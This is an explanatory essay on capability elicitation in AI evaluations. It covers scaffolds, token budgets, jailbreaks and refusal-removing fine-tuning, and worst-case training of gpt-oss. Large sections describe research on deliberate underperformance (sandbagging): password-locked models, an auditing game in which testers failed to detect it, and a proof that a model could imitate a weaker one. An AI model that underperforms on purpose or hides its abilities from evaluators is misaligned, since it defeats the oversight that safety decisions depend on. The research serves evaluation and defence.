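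Earlier results show that revealing an ability can take little effort. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that another model had already solved these problems.

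### Tools and scaffolds

Some failures persist however well the evaluator words the prompt, because the model can't see or check something it needs. The best-known example is exploiting a software flaw called a buffer overflow, where GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%. A program with this flaw copies input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the input's length, so a long input overwrites the neighbouring data. To exploit it, an attacker has to work out exactly how long the input should be and what the overflowing part should contain.

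A model scored 5% on CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test of exploiting software flaws. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a scaffold with a debugger, which shows what is in memory as a program runs, and a tool for running Python code. The model could now try an input, look at the result and correct its mistake, where before it had to get the number of bytes right by reading the code. It scored 71% with a single attempt at each flaw, and Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited every flaw when it had several attempts.

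It's hard to compare a gain like this with a gain on a mathematics test. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring such gains by the increase in training compute (the total computation used to train a model) that would have improved the model by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The AI Security Institute also gives a range of five to twenty times. These figures depend heavily on the task, though. For example, a debugger may help as much as a very large increase in training compute on buffer overflow problems but make no difference on a history exam.

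### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also let the model try again. Suppose it has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.05 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* = 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An evaluator who stops at the first success, or after 50 failures, makes only about 18 attempts on average.

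The formula holds only if *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next and the attempts are independent. When a model attacks a network, *p* may change because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. If the model misreads the question in the same way every time, the attempts aren't independent, and fifty are hardly better than one.

People often put an average score into the formula, which gives too high an answer when tasks differ in difficulty. A model that scores 5% because it always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others will still score 5% after fifty attempts. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports a less extreme example. Qwen3-14B, a small open model given further training in computer security, solved 7.7% of a set of hacking challenges on one attempt. If it had a 7.7% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, it would solve 14.8% in two attempts. The measured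 figure was 9.6%, so the second attempt added less than a third of what the formula predicts.

The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's mathematics problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. If it had a 9% chance of making progress on each problem in each run, ten more runs on the remaining 3,600 or so should bring progress on about 60% of those. If it would make progress on the same 372 every time and never on the rest, ten more runs would add nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the overall success rate doesn't show where.

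Even when the formula is right, successful attempts are of little use unless someone can identify them. That is easy when the task is to retrieve a hidden flag or write a program that passes certain tests, but much harder when it is to give medical advice. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Further submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the models were told after each one whether it was right, but by only 9 without that feedback.

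In both figures, a question counts as solved if any submission was correct. A user without an answer key would have to rely on the model's first or last answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of their tests. On medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Longer runs

A model can also use extra computing power to continue a single attempt. It can explore a network, notice that a line of attack has failed, and go back and try another. For a long time this had limited use because a model can only take in a certain amount of text at once, so it lost track of what it had done. Evaluators now use compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and the scaffold replaces the full record with the summary.

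AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025. Before then, extra budget rarely made much difference. Newer models kept improving up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. (These totals include text that the model rereads at each step, so it writes far fewer than 50 million tokens.)

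Long runs were surprisingly cheap. The average cost at the 50-million limit was about $10, and no run cost as much as $60. The expense of such an evaluation comes from testing many tasks several times.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Each attempt might then cost about $250, which is a lot for an evaluator with hundreds of tasks but very little for an attacker with one target.

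A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI estimates, from its own hacking tasks and a set of software tasks, that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. Tasks vary widely around this trend. AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April. The trend explains why no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

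AISI estimated that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 2 hours long when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks 14 hours long when given 50 million. Lyptus Research found a similar rise with a different set of tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

### Which kind of effort helps?

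McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared several kinds of extra effort on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave every model the same simple scaffold and ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. The tests included Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and TerminalBench (work at a command line).

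| Test | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from further submissions | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 18.9 points |
| HealthBench | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 28.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 6.3 points |

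The gains overlap, so we can't add them. The first column compares the usual published token limit with the study's much higher one. In the last column, the total number of tokens stays the same, and the model gets credit if any of the ten runs succeeds. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain because they come from only 12 problems.

Extra tokens produced only small gains on the two software tests, partly because the comparison starts from budgets that are already large. Evaluators allow up to about 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. When AISI started from a lower budget, comparing 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%.

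Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into several short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did slightly worse that way than with one long run. Newer models also solved more tasks on their first submission to Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, which left fewer for later submissions to solve. An evaluator who relies on methods that worked for older models, such as running many short attempts, might therefore use the budget poorly on a new one.

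Money can also be wasted within a run. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low token limit, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very high limit, much of the money is spent continuing runs long after the model has made a fatal mistake. The cost per success is lowest at a limit between these two, but that limit doesn't show the most the model can do. Someone who needs only one success, and can afford it, may do better with a higher limit.

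### Refusals and further training

Removing refusals takes very little effort if the evaluator has the right access. A developer can supply a version of the model without its safeguards, like those that AISI tested on the Zero Energy network. Without the developer's help, an evaluator has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Either method raises the score only on tasks that the model refused but could have done.

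A score measured without safeguards is a lower bound on what the model can do for people who have stolen its weights or found an equally effective jailbreak. It may be far above what an ordinary user could get from the public version. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and what they did to bypass them.

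Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, is usually the most demanding method because it requires access to the weights, suitable examples and computing power. But it can correct habits that prompts don't reliably change, such as giving up too early or choosing the wrong tool. Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of the hacking challenges on one attempt before its training in computer security and 7.7% afterwards. The training used synthetic records of an agent working through such challenges, so nobody had to run thousands of real ones.

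Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A group without the money to train a leading model might therefore easily afford to improve one whose weights it had obtained.

### Which failures should evaluators repair?

Evaluators can't try everything, so they need a way to decide which failures deserve more work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published guidelines for this in 2024. The aim was to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Evaluators first give the model basic tools and room to reason. They then run it on practice tasks and look at why it fails.

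METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Some failures involve a trade-off. A model might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

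On the final test, evaluators can fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success. They have to count real failures as failures, after making an honest effort to reduce them on the practice tasks. They can treat a trade-off as either kind of failure, provided they tried to fix the most important trade-offs during practice. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

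If a failure is counted as a success, the score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. It becomes an estimate of the model's score after a hypothetical repair, and the model might still have failed later in the task for another reason. Running the task again avoids this problem. METR acknowledged that its recommendations were informed guesses and that it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

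The AI Security Institute's protocol addresses the narrower problem of how to tell whether a change to the prompt or scaffold helps. Researchers first measure a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot study. They keep test material out of the material they use to improve the model's performance. They also report changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

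NAAIMES builds on this protocol and suggests how to divide the tasks. Evaluators look closely at two to five of them, use 70 to 80% to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. This prevents the upward bias that comes from choosing the best of many prompts, but it makes the final test small. If 25 of 100 tasks remain and the model solves about half, the standard error is 10 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

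The guide also warns that a model may score low because the evaluator is testing a degraded copy, not because of the prompts. Companies that run models for customers sometimes compress them to save money or set them up incorrectly. NAAIMES recommends comparing a few results with the developer's published scores before starting the full test.

### When the curve flattens

The share of tasks solved usually rises quickly with the number of tokens allowed, then levels off. This plateau shows how far more tokens can raise the score when everything else stays the same, which may be less than the model can achieve. If the score levels off at 40%, *C*(*B*) is at least about 40% once the budget covers that procedure, but a different scaffold might still reach 70%.

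On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added almost nothing. But dividing the tokens among ten separate runs raised the share of conversations with a good answer from 50% to 78%. Part of that increase comes from letting the grader choose the best of ten answers, which a patient couldn't do. Even so, the models could produce better answers than they gave in one long run.

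Evaluators' stopping rules can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, most unsuccessful runs ended this way, with tokens left over. A different prompt or a hint might have led the model to a different answer, but raising the token limit alone would not have helped these runs.

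A model that fails a task after running out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet a much larger budget improved its success rate only negligibly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), however, found that success on the same benchmark rose with spending.

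*Beyond Success Rate* also tested models on a defensive task, searching security records to reconstruct an attack. Higher spending did not reliably help on this task. The models often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the crucial information. Better instructions about where to look might have helped more than a larger budget, though we can't tell from the spending curve.

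A flat curve is stronger evidence of a real limit if several very different methods level off at about the same score. Even then, evaluators know less than astronomers do when a minimum mass stops changing. Astronomers know from the formula for *K* that the missing factor is sin *i*, but evaluators have no formula that lists what their procedure leaves out. The model might need a debugger, a clearer prompt or another month of training, or it might be unable to do the task at all.

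## Can evaluators tell how far the capability lies above the score?

Astronomers can use geometry to calculate the odds that a planet is much heavier than its minimum mass, even when they don't know the tilt of its orbit. Evaluators would like similar odds for the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score and the best score attainable within a stated budget. They have no comparable geometry to work from, so they have to rely on substitutes, all of which require assumptions that are hard to check.

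### No counterpart to random orientation

Astronomers can calculate the odds for planets without measuring any tilts, by assuming only that the orientation of a distant orbit is unrelated to the Earth's position.

An elicitation gap depends on who does the testing. Suppose the best attainable score on some set of tasks is 70% for a given budget. A skilled team might reach 65% and a hurried one 40%, so the same model has a gap of 5 points for one team and 30 for the other. The gap also depends on the task, because a tool that greatly improves results on one kind of problem may be useless on another. It can change over time too, because a better scaffold invented next year may raise the best attainable score for the same model and budget.

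A model may also respond to being tested, even without intending to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Deliberate underperformance would be a more serious problem, because the gap between capability and score might then be largest on the dangerous tasks that evaluators care about most. Astronomers would have a similar problem if heavy planets tended to turn their orbits face-on when observed.

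### Three hundred failures

Evaluators can put an upper bound on the success rate of the particular procedure they used. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 failures the bound is 0.99%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that a measured rate of zero is an estimate and does not prove that success is impossible. Drug safety researchers use a simpler version, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at 3/*n* after *n* failures. The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

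| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The bound applies to one prompt, one set of tools and one token limit. It is an upper bound on *S*(*e*), the expected score under the procedure *e*, and does not limit *C*(*B*), the best expected score within a budget *B*. Doctors have the same difficulty when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

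A success rate of 1% may also be high enough to worry about. If the true rate equals the upper bound, another *n* attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. So an evaluator whose *n* attempts all fail can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would probably succeed at least once in *n* attempts.

We learn even less from failures when the event is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful responses. We would expect this result 77% of the time if the true rate of harm were 1 in 2,000, and 59% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. The result is thus 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%. It would take about 6,000 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds between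 the two rates by a factor of 20.

Evaluators often claim more than their tests can support. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their exact tests to published results and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were based on too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them. They also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators check as they go whether they have enough evidence to stop. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators can't save trials by stopping as soon as the ordinary bound gives a result they like, because that bound assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance.

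### From one task to a family of tasks

People usually want to know how well a model can do a whole family of tasks, most of which nobody will ever test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about the whole family.

Evaluators often can for average performance. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of user, and each kind draws questions evenly from its own half of a common pool. An evaluator can sample from the whole pool and estimate the average score for every kind at once, because each question is relevant to many kinds. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of kinds. If their questions don't overlap at all, the evaluator has to test each kind separately, so 1,000 kinds need at least 1,000 times as much testing as one.

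The worst case is much harder to estimate than the average. A task with 20 yes-or-no settings has 1,048,576 versions. If a model fails on all of them except a block of 101 neighbouring ones, an evaluator who tries 1,000 versions without knowing where the block is has less than a 10% chance of hitting it. The evaluator could estimate the average success rate, about 0.01%, quite well, but the model would still succeed for an attacker who found the block.

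Wu and colleagues prove that no cleverer way of choosing tests solves this problem in general, even for quite simple computer circuits. The proof is about rare errors in a circuit that seems perfect, but it applies equally to rare successes in one that seems incapable. They expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. The limits disappear when a system has enough structure. For example, some simple mathematical functions can't be slightly wrong, because any error changes the answer to half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities in language models have that kind of structure.

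### Records of earlier gaps

Evaluators could estimate the gap between a new model's score and its capability from older models whose weights have not changed since release. For each older model, they would compare the first score with the best score anyone has since obtained within a given budget.

Suppose evaluators have *n* such gaps, and the new model's gap is effectively another random draw from the same population. Each of the *n* + 1 gaps is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the others is 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 earlier gaps, the largest would be a 95% upper bound on the new one. This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is the closest evaluators can get to the astronomers' odds.

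The gaps published for older models are probably a biased guide to the gap for a new one. People publish a scaffold that greatly raises a score but seldom publish one that makes no difference, so the published gaps are too large on average. Other biases make them too small. People have had only a year to improve the score of a model released a year ago, and they lose interest in old models when better ones appear. Newer models can also use tools and long runs that would not have helped older ones.

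Nineteen gaps may also contain much less information than nineteen independent ones would, because one invention can raise the scores of many models at once. Evaluators could remove some of these problems by re-testing every model on a fixed schedule, with a fixed budget, and publishing all the results. Even then, the gaps for models that did their best would be a poor guide to how far a model's capability lies above its score when it hasn't done its best.

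### Abilities that researchers hide on purpose

An elicitation method is hard to judge when nobody knows the model's full capability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to perform like a much weaker model. The score with the password gave them a known ceiling, so they could measure how close other methods came to it without the password.

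They tried this on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exams and explaining the mistakes in a piece of code. The most effective method was further training on good sample answers. On tasks that call for long answers, a single sample often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exams took a few hundred samples, probably because each answer is short and contains little information. The models ended up close to the ceiling on everything except explaining mistakes, where a large gap remained however many samples they were trained on.

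The quality of the samples mattered more than their number. When the samples came from a weaker model, scores rose above that model's level but often stayed well below the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used samples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried rewarding correct answers without providing samples. This usually worked if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. In mathematics, where the model started very weak, there were too few correct answers to reward, and training recovered much less.

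Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which Mahran describes in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). They added models trained so that their internal activity would break down on chosen subjects. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the abilities of both kinds of model. On a programming task, a model of the second kind recovered its ability only after further training. An evaluator who relied on prompts alone would have concluded that this model couldn't do the task.

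These results are encouraging, but an artificial lock may be easier to remove than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in very small models. Models trained with a lock from the start needed two to four times as many samples to unlock as those that acquired it afterwards. The experiments are also limited to abilities that researchers already know how to bring out, since they need the ceiling for comparison. A method might recover all of these abilities and still miss others.

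### An auditing game

Evaluators who suspect deliberate underperformance have to distinguish it from ordinary weakness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether they can, run by researchers from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform, though they included decoys with odd but harmless habits. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming deliberately.

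The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be underperforming. Different prompts also raised the honest models' scores, sometimes by more than an underperforming model's, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

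In a second round of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a stronger model removed the underperformance completely, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have averaged 2.5. One model underperformed only on a hacking test, and the team ran out of time to train the models on that test.

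Taylor and colleagues later ran the missing training, and the score on the hacking test rose by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13 points. Training therefore did more than remove the underperformance, and using the gain from training to measure its size would have given an answer almost three times too large. Two of the honest models also gained 10 points on one test or another.

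For an evaluator who wants the highest valid lower bound, it doesn't matter why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on samples of the test tasks, whether or not anyone suspects underperformance. But the samples have to be close to the real task. For the model that underperformed only on the hacking test, training on other tasks made almost no difference. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this method fails for abilities beyond those of any human, and for new kinds of attack, because nobody has samples to train on.

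The experiment involved only one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round, so it shows that detection can fail but not how often. The underperformance was also artificial. A model might be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about its strategy, or harder if it adapted to the testers' methods.

### A test team stronger than the attackers

An evaluator may only need to know what certain people could do with a model, not everything the model can do. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer proposes that a test team stand in for the people who might misuse the model. If 100 full-time contractors can't get it to do something dangerous, lone terrorists probably can't either, because there are fewer of them and they are probably less skilled. The team's best result is then an upper bound on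 what those people could achieve, even though it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

We can see what this argument assumes by writing it out. Let *T* be the team's budget and *A* the attackers' budget. If the team can afford every procedure that the attackers can, then

*C*(*A*) ≤ *C*(*T*)

But the team doesn't know *C*(*T*). It knows only roughly the value of *S*(*e*) for the best procedure it found, which is also at most *C*(*T*). The attackers might still find a better prompt that needs few resources and that the team never tried, in which case *C*(*A*) would be higher than *S*(*e*). So the team has to search better than the attackers as well as have more resources.

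Attackers may have an advantage in numbers. If each of 1,000 amateurs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a prompt that the team missed, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Clymer allows for this by comparing the team with all likely attackers combined. That works for lone terrorists, but many other people look for such prompts out of curiosity and publish what they find.

Clymer accepts that no team can stand in for the entire research community, so he suggests that developers repeat their tests as new methods come out. That way, the team can use any method attackers can read about. Each result is valid only until the next important discovery. The plan also depends on the developer's ability to respond. It can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that someone has published or stolen.

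Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for the misuse of existing models. They agree that evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they think current tests fall well short of what the argument requires. Comparing evaluators with attackers is especially hard when the attacker is a government, because outsiders don't know how skilled its experts are.

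The argument has to change if the model itself might underperform. The evaluators then need a second stand-in, a version of the model that they have trained to do its best. In Clymer's example, they have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training may never correct it. Training on human examples can also hold a model back, because its best strategy may not be a human one. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

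### Training for the worst case

A developer can also act as the attacker. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

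They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals almost to zero without noticeably harming its other abilities, and then trained it further in each subject. The effect in biology was large, partly because refusals had hidden much of what the model could do. On one set of questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than the human experts.

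Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal on average.

In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. Neither the retrained model nor o3 could take over any of the simulated networks without hints. Several other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" level in either subject.

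This is much better evidence than a test of the public version, because it includes the steps that a serious attacker would probably take. But the result is still the score of one procedure, even if an expensive one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data were limited and their scaffolds were simple. An attacker might also restore some of the knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

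The hacking failures are another reason for caution, because many came from poor use of time or giving up too early rather than from ignorance of computer security. A better scaffold might correct these habits, and repeated attempts would also help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model could solve 75% of the hardest challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for someone searching published software for flaws, but an attacker who tried it on a live network would probably attract attention.

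The imagined attacker also had only the methods available in mid-2025. People can still download gpt-oss and combine it with newer methods, and OpenAI can't reverse the release if a later test gives a worse result. Worst-case training is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can repeat it and act on the results.

### Looking inside the model

Astronomers often learn a planet's true mass by using a second instrument to measure the star's sideways motion, which the spectrograph misses. Evaluators might similarly look at a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

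In the auditing game, the testers used probes, which are simple programs trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones by patterns in a model's internal activity. For one of the underperforming models, the probes gave high readings on many different tests, and the readings fell when researchers supplied the password after the game. The probes gave no useful signal for the other model, and some harmless habits of speech also produced high readings. The testers trusted the probes so little that they ignored the correct warning about the first model.

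Even a more reliable probe might, at best, show that a model was underperforming without showing by how much. Nobody has a formula that converts a probe's reading into percentage points on a test. Astronomers, by contrast, can use astrometry to predict Doppler measurements in metres per second, because both describe the star's orbit.

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence. If its reading differs between two inputs, the model's internal activity must differ too. But Mahran points out that if the reading is the same, the model may still distinguish between the inputs in a way the probe doesn't detect.

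Another method does give a result in percentage points. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose work Mahran summarises, added random noise to models' weights. This normally makes a model worse, but when a model was told to underperform, some noise raised its score, probably because the underperformance was more fragile than the underlying ability. The rise was statistically significant for all 17 combinations of model and test that they tried. In another experiment, a developer's note gave a model a reason to underperform, and its score on 30 mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy runs.

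The higher score is a better lower bound, but if the score doesn't rise, the model may still have been underperforming. Mahran predicts that the method will work less well on difficult tasks, where the noise may destroy the ability before it removes the underperformance. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

### What behaviour alone can't show

Mahran also offers a general proof that tests of behaviour can set a minimum for capability but never a maximum. The proof starts from what the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. Someone with full colour vision can sort cards as a colour-blind person would, by treating certain colours as the same, but the colour-blind person can't do the reverse because some of the cards look identical to them. A test can therefore expose a distinction that someone is unable to make, but it can't show that they make no finer distinctions than their answers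 reveal.

In symbols, let *E*(*s*) be what the evaluator perceives when shown an input *s*, and *M*(*s*) what the model perceives. Suppose that the model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. Then there is some function *h* for which

*E*(*s*) = *h*(*M*(*s*))

The model can in principle use *h* to work out what the evaluator perceives and base its answer only on that. But if the model can't distinguish two inputs, it must give both the same answer, so it will get at least one wrong if they have no correct answer in common.

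If a strong model imitates a weaker one perfectly, nobody can tell the two apart from their behaviour, however good the tests are. Barnett and Thiergart attribute the lack of upper bounds mainly to poor elicitation, which more effort might improve, but on Mahran's account more effort doesn't help while the imitation is perfect. He concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

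The proof shows that such an imitation is possible, but not that any real model could do it. A model would need to know exactly how the weaker one behaves, including its mistakes. The proof also applies only to a model that stays the same during the test. Training and noise both change the model, which is why they could reveal abilities in the experiments above.

Astronomers face an equally strict limit, since no amount of Doppler data reveals the tilt of a single planet's orbit. They can still give odds for the true mass because they know how often each tilt occurs. Mahran's proof doesn't rule out similar odds for AI models, but evaluators would have to get them from something other than the model's behaviour on the test. They would need to know how common underperformance is among models of that kind and how large it tends to be.

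### Are probable upper bounds good enough?

Barnett and Thiergart state that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what an AI system can do, and that more thorough testing won't change this. Some people who work on evaluations agree that an upper bound can't be guaranteed but think it can be forecast. For example, a team that had spent a million dollars on elicitation might estimate what ten or a hundred million would achieve over the next few years, and give a limit that it was 95% sure nobody would exceed.

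The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart mainly deny that anyone can prove an ability absent, which the forecasters don't claim to do. Both sides accept that the budget matters. They differ over whether anyone has good enough grounds for the 95%.

Forecasters could test whether their upper limits are sound by keeping a record of their forecasts. If the limits are sound, later testers should exceed about 1 in 20 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%, forecasters would need 59 independent forecasts with no failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With one failure, they would need 93. That would take a long time if each forecast covered several years, and the forecasts wouldn't be truly independent, because one new technique could make many of them fail at once. Six-month forecasts would be quicker to check, and developers could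 update them at each re-test.

Evaluators therefore seem able to set a probable upper bound, provided the model stays on secure servers, the likely attackers are less capable than the test team, and experts can write good sample answers for the task. Such a bound is much harder to justify for a model that may be underperforming on purpose, or for abilities that no human can demonstrate. Even a forecaster with a perfect record on ordinary models might have no good reason to put 95% on a limit in either case.

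## What can be decided from a lower bound?

Many decisions about planets and AI models depend on whether some quantity is above a threshold. If a lower bound is above the threshold, the true value must be too. If the lower bound is below it, the true value could be on either side, and we can't decide without knowing how far above the bound the true value might be.

### Planet or brown dwarf?

Astronomers often draw the line between planets and brown dwarfs at 13 Jupiter masses, because objects above about that mass become hot enough inside to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A companion with a minimum mass of 14 Jupiter masses is over the line whatever the tilt of its orbit, so astronomers can classify it as a brown dwarf without measuring the tilt.

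This assumes the minimum is accurate. If the star's mass is uncertain by 15%, a minimum of 14 Jupiter masses is uncertain by about 1.4, and a companion on a nearly edge-on orbit could be slightly lighter than 13 Jupiter masses. It is safer to compare the threshold with the bottom of the uncertainty range.

A companion with a minimum mass of 5 Jupiters exceeds 13 only if sin *i* is less than 5/13, which means an inclination below 22.6 degrees. If orbits point at random, the chance of that is

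1 − √(1 − (5/13)²) = 1 − 12/13 = 1/13

or about 7.7%. Other minimum masses give very different odds:

| Minimum mass (Jupiters) | Exceeds 13 Jupiters if the inclination is below | Chance for a random orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4° | 0.3% |
| 5 | 22.6° | 7.7% |
| 8 | 38° | 21% |
| 10 | 50° | 36% |
| 12 | 67° | 62% |
| 14 | any inclination | 100% |

By this calculation, the companion of HD 114762, whose minimum mass is 11 times Jupiter's, had a 47% chance of being over the line. The calculation does not account for how rarely brown dwarfs orbit close to Sun-like stars.

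The 7.7% figure also rests on the assumption that each doubling of mass contains equally many companions. If each doubling contains half as many as the one before, the chance falls to 2.5%, and if each contains twice as many, it rises to 25%. Most astronomers would be content to list the object as a probable planet in any of these cases, because they can correct the catalogue later.

### Why a model has no such percentage

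Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards to any model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks within a certain budget. A new model solves 40%. The developer wants to know the chance that better elicitation would add at least 20 percentage points.

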